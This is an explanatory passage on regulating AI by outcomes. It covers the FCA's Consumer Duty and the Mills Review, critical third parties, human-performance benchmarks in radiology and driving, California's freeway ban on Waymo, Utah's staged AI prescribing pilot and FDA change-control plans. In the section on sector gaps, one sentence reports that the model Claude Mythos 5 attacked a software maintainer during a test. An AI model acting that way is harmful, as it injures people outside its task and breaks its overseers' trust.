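Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its AI closely produces the evidence a regulator needs to punish it, while a firm that barely monitors its AI can claim ignorance. Leniency for self-reporting partly corrects this incentive to avoid monitoring. A regulator can go further by requiring monitoring and treating missing records as a breach, although this adds a process rule to a system meant to judge results.

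### Named managers and good outcomes in British finance

If the bank also lends in Britain, it has to satisfy the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals answerable for parts of the business and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. Personal accountability gives a manager more reason to object to a risky system than a fine on the bank, which might be treated as just another cost.

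In July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concludes that this framework remains sound but will come under strain as firms delegate more to AI. It uses a five-level scale similar to that of Feng and colleagues, but at the review's third level the AI advises and the human decides.

| Rules | Early levels of delegation | First serious pressure |
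|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Work well while AI recommends and a person decides | When AI acts within set limits and people only monitor it |
| Consumer Duty | The same | The same |
| Operational resilience: keeping important services running | Already complicated, because many firms depend on a few suppliers | When AI prepares actions and a person approves them |
| Regulatory perimeter: the activities that need FCA authorisation | Works well while AI only gives information | When AI makes personal recommendations |

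The version of the loan agent that decides on applications and pays out loans is at the top of this scale. Suppose the AI company updates the model overnight and the agent starts asking more self-employed people for payslips. The manager responsible for lending did not choose the update and may not have known about it. She could still show that she had taken reasonable steps if the bank tested new versions before using them, tracked abandoned applications and could switch back to the old version. If the bank did none of these things, she would struggle to use the update as an excuse.

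Firms told Mills that they wanted clearer guidance on such questions, not new rules. He recommends that the FCA consider seven courses of action:

- reviewing the influence of general-purpose chatbots on people's finances within three to six months;
- coordinating more closely with other authorities, including on AI incidents that affect many firms at once;
- tracking how much firms delegate to AI, and clarifying how existing duties apply;
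- expanding its AI Lab so that it can assess models itself;
- developing a framework for agents that act for customers, under mandates that customers can limit and revoke;
- using AI in its own supervision to find patterns across firms;
- developing a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money.

These are proposals to the FCA's board. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expects the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime to stay unchanged, and a publication on good and poor practice to follow later in 2026. That publication may affect the loan agent more than most of the seven recommendations, because managers could learn from it which tests and records the FCA expects. It could also weaken the duty in the way Reed and colleagues describe, if firms treat its examples as all they have to do.

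Mills does not define a good outcome numerically. The FCA could reasonably treat an unusually high rate of abandoned applications as evidence of a breach, but the bank has no fixed limit to design for. The regulator can therefore respond to harms that nobody foresaw, but firms lose the certainty that standards offer.

### Outsourcing rules and critical third parties

The FCA's outsourcing rules affect suppliers indirectly, through their contracts with regulated firms. A firm must ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its work, cooperates with the FCA, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these rules led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. A small lender has little bargaining power against a large AI company, but it gains some when every regulated lender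 has to demand the same terms. Even so, AI suppliers are likely to resist promising how an autonomous agent will perform, because they cannot predict all of its actions.

Britain has a more direct power over suppliers on which much of the financial system depends. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The company must then assess its resilience every year, test how it would cope with severe scenarios and take part in incident exercises. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) describes how a cloud infrastructure failure in October 2025 showed the risk of this dependence by affecting numerous financial firms at once.

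The Treasury first designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and oversight began on 13 July 2026 (FCA, 2026, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine has developing AI models as its main business. Oversight covers only specific systemic services, so designating a cloud company does not automatically extend oversight to every AI model it offers.

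UK financial firms already rely widely on outside AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53 per cent of the systems that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Reed and colleagues expect the few large model developers to become candidates for designation as finance comes to rely on them. They warn that foreign governments may object to British oversight of their companies.

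Designation would still leave a gap, because the regime is about resilience. Suppose forty lenders use the same model, which runs without interruption for a year but wrongly rejects self-employed applicants at all of them. It would pass a resilience test. Mills suggests that the FCA ask the government to extend its powers over critical third parties beyond systemic issues.

### AI that performs as well as a human

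Some legal duties require "reasonable care" or "best efforts" rather than a measurable result. A judge can assess a human's efforts by imagining what another person would have done, but cannot easily do the same for an AI. Reed and colleagues propose that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. People already accept that level of performance, and a firm that uses AI would face a familiar risk, since its employees also make mistakes and occasionally break the rules.

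Reading medical scans is one of the easier tasks on which to compare the two, because doctors can later establish who was ill. Yet even there the answer may depend on which mistakes matter more. Take 10,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer:

| | Cancers found | Healthy people wrongly called back |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 90 | 495 (5%) |
| AI | 94 | 891 (9%) |

The AI finds four more cancers than the radiologist but sends 396 more healthy people for further tests. Before a regulator can call the AI as good as the radiologist, it has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found. Reed and colleagues add that society might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than a specialist if specialists are scarce and the system greatly shortens the wait.

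Most work has no agreed measure of quality, so Reed and colleagues would rely on the judgement of peers, as courts do when they ask doctors about another doctor's treatment. A regulator could ask experienced lenders to review files decided by clerks and by the agent, without telling them which were which. This would expose many bad refusals, but it would miss applicants who gave up before the agent reached a decision, unless the regulator included their files too.

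The standard also depends on which human the regulator compares the agent with. If the average clerk wrongly refuses 3 per cent of reliable applicants and a careful clerk refuses 1 per cent, an agent that wrongly refuses 2 per cent meets the standard of the average clerk but not that of the careful one.

Comparing one AI with one person can also hide the effect of many firms using the same system. Suppose a reliable applicant tries three lenders, each of which wrongly refuses 2 per cent of such people. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If all three use the same agent and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 2 per cent, or 20,000 in a million. The agent is as accurate as the clerks it replaced, but far more reliable applicants are refused by all three lenders. Human mistakes are never fully independent, so the real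 difference would be smaller, but a regulator should still compare outcomes across all lenders as well as individual decisions.

### The careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes human driving a safety benchmark for self-driving vehicles in British law. Before authorising a self-driving vehicle for public roads, the transport secretary must consider whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, with particular regard to a published statement of safety principles. Those principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads are safer with the vehicles than they would be without them.

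The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) is a consultation on the draft principles. It recounts three standards that the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had considered:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

The average driver is the weakest benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose average drivers have 100 injury crashes over a given distance and careful and competent drivers have 50. A self-driving car with 70 would be safer than the average but would fail the careful and competent standard.

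The Department for Transport proposes to require only that automated vehicles match careful and competent drivers. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a way that testers could measure, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could save lives. It also wants to match a United Nations regulation that uses the same standard. Its separate summary of earlier responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), records the objection that the public expects more of machines than of people, as it does of trains and aircraft. In the department's research, support grew once people understood that the standard was above that of the average driver.

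Counting crashes would be a slow way to apply the standard. Britain has about five road deaths for every billion miles driven. A fleet would have to cover about 600 million miles without a death before a regulator could be 95 per cent confident that its death rate was no worse than the average. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths, the distance doubles. A new company cannot drive that far before it has permission to operate.

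The draft therefore concentrates on behaviour that an examiner can observe, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority takes a similar approach but defines the human driver more precisely. For automated lane-keeping systems, it defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

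Behaviour is a sensible basis for a first decision, but a machine may drive smoothly through a test and then make a mistake that few people would. The Act deals with this by adding annual assessments of the vehicles' performance and continuing powers over them. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*), so nobody yet knows how strictly the government will apply the standard. In the meantime, companies can seek permits for automated passenger services under a scheme that Lightwood's *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (2026) announced for spring 2026.

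### Waymo's average and its freeway failure

Waymo's record in the United States shows why a regulator needs information about both average performance and particular failures. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but over that distance the difference is too large to dismiss as chance.

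On 11 November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

A failure of this kind hardly changes the average crash rate. Suppose Waymo's cars had 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000, a reduction of 82 per cent. Five more crashes caused by confusion at road closures would lower the reduction to 81.5 per cent. But those five crashes could injure road workers, who gain nothing from the cars' better driving elsewhere.

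California responded reasonably to both the cars' average safety record and their known fault by barring them from the roads where they had failed, which is a rule about affordances. A ban on all driverless rides would have sent passengers back to human drivers, who injure more people according to Waymo's figures. Relying on the average would have left the fault in place on fast roads.

To lift the restriction, California would need evidence about freeway closures, such as trials with cones, workers and police cars in different positions. Another 100 million good miles on city streets would add little to that evidence. Regulators could treat the loan agent the same way. If it lent well to employees and badly to the self-employed, they could require a clerk to handle self-employed applicants while the agent continued with the rest.

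### Prescribing in stages

Utah is reducing doctors' oversight of an AI system in stages as the system treats more patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot, begun on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

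The list of treatments keeps most mistakes minor, and the doctor's review makes mistakes less likely while evidence is scarce.

Checking a few hundred patients provides modest evidence of safety. If the doctor finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. A harmful reaction that affects one patient in 2,000 would have only about a one in five chance of appearing among those 500. That risk of missing a reaction may be acceptable for skin creams, but it would be reckless to use the same schedule for a drug whose rare side effects can kill.

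The weekly sample will probably miss a single unusual mistake, but it is better at catching a new fault that affects many patients. If an update makes the AI choose badly for 5 per cent of patients and the doctor checks 20 cases a week, the doctor has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one bad choice in the first week and an 87 per cent chance within two weeks.

A patient count alone is a weak reason to loosen supervision, because an AI can reach 100 patients even if the doctor had to correct a third of its prescriptions. A regulator copying this approach should add a condition on results, such as no more than one serious correction in the first 100 cases, and return the AI to closer review after a major update.

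### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators traditionally approve a device in a fixed form, which makes updates a problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can now approve some future changes along with the device, under a power that Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan". Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

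For example, the manufacturer of software that looks for broken bones on X-rays might expect to retrain it on images from new machines. The plan could allow an update if the new version finds at least 95 per cent of fractures in a set of images kept for testing and raises false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of the healthy images. The manufacturer could then release a version to hospitals that finds 96 per cent of fractures with false alarms on 8 per cent of healthy images, but not one that finds 97 per cent with false alarms on 12 per cent.

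The regulator judges the limits on changes to a device once, and the manufacturer can then improve the device within them. This answers part of the complaint that fixed rules don't suit products that change. The EU AI Act treats planned changes in a similar way.

The method works only for changes that somebody can describe in advance. A manufacturer that builds on another company's general-purpose model may not control when that model changes or know how it has changed. The manufacturer could freeze the version it uses, or run the agreed tests before accepting a new one. Reusing the same test images would also bring back specification overfitting, so the plan should require new ones periodically.

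### Gaps and conflicts between sectors

The invoice assistant from the earlier example may have no sector regulator, because a company needs no licence to pay its own bills. A regulator's powers may also cover only part of a service. Reed and colleagues describe an investigation by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, into the social network X. Ofcom could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of users encountering illegal AI-generated images, but had no power to investigate the creation of such images by the separate Grok service.

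Finance has a similar gap. Mills found that about 26 per cent of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. A bank that recommends a pension to a customer must follow the FCA's rules on advice, but a chatbot that gives a similar answer may fall outside them, and its users may have no formal route to compensation. Mills therefore wants an early review of the perimeter, the boundary of what the FCA regulates. He also wants the FCA to seek new direct powers over designated activities and digital markets.

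Sector regulation is least suited to the most dangerous capabilities. A model that can break into many kinds of network creates a risk for every sector, but each regulator can do little more than tell its own firms to improve their defences. For example, no bank or transport regulator was responsible for Claude Mythos 5 when it attacked a software maintainer during a test.

Where several regulators do have power, the duties they enforce can conflict. Reed and colleagues list the laws that apply to an EU bank with a credit-scoring system, including the GDPR, the AI Act, consumer credit law, equality law and financial regulation, and argue that these impose incompatible requirements on the same system. For instance, to check whether the system treats ethnic groups equally, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law tightly restricts. The AI Act permits the use of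 such data to detect bias, but only under strict conditions. If the check finds bias, the result may be evidence that the bank has breached several laws, which gives a cautious bank another reason not to check.

Regulators can reduce this problem by agreeing on one set of tests and records that a firm can show to all of them. Britain's regulators of finance, data, competition and communications already have a joint forum that could do this. Agreement is harder across borders, especially on subjects such as online speech, where countries want different results.

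### Scarce expertise and late evidence

Results-based rules give the regulator the difficult job of recognising bad results and working out whether AI caused them. Mills wants the FCA to build an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI continuously looks for warning signs across firms and human supervisors decide what to do. The FCA has since announced plans to become an "agentic regulator" (Law360, *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*). Such a system could detect a rise in self-employed people abandoning applications across forty lenders, even if the rise at each lender was small. But if the FCA used the same underlying model as the banks, it might miss the same problems they do.

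Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators might require the large AI suppliers to analyse systemic risks, since their staff have most of the expertise. That would put the suppliers in charge of finding faults in their own products. Microsoft, which sells AI to financial firms and is now a critical third party, funded the research. The suggestion is easier to defend if the regulator can check the analysis with its own staff or an independent auditor.

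Even an expert regulator may act late. The Dutch tax authority was fined years after its system had harmed families, and no penalty could give them back the years they lost. With AI, such damage can grow faster. At 1,440 applications a day, the loan agent handles about 130,000 in a quarter, so a regulator that reads quarterly reports could learn of a fault after it had affected thousands of people. A rule that applies only after an irreversible harm, such as a death, is useful mainly as a deterrent.

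Regulators in transport and medicine deal with this by requiring permission first, and regulators of other activities can use earlier signs of trouble. Some respondents to the Department for Transport wanted companies to report near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are more common and can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. A bank's equivalents would include abandoned applications, decisions that staff reverse and payments that the cap blocks. Companies and regulators would have to agree on what counts, since a firm that defines a near miss narrowly will appear safer than one that reports everything.
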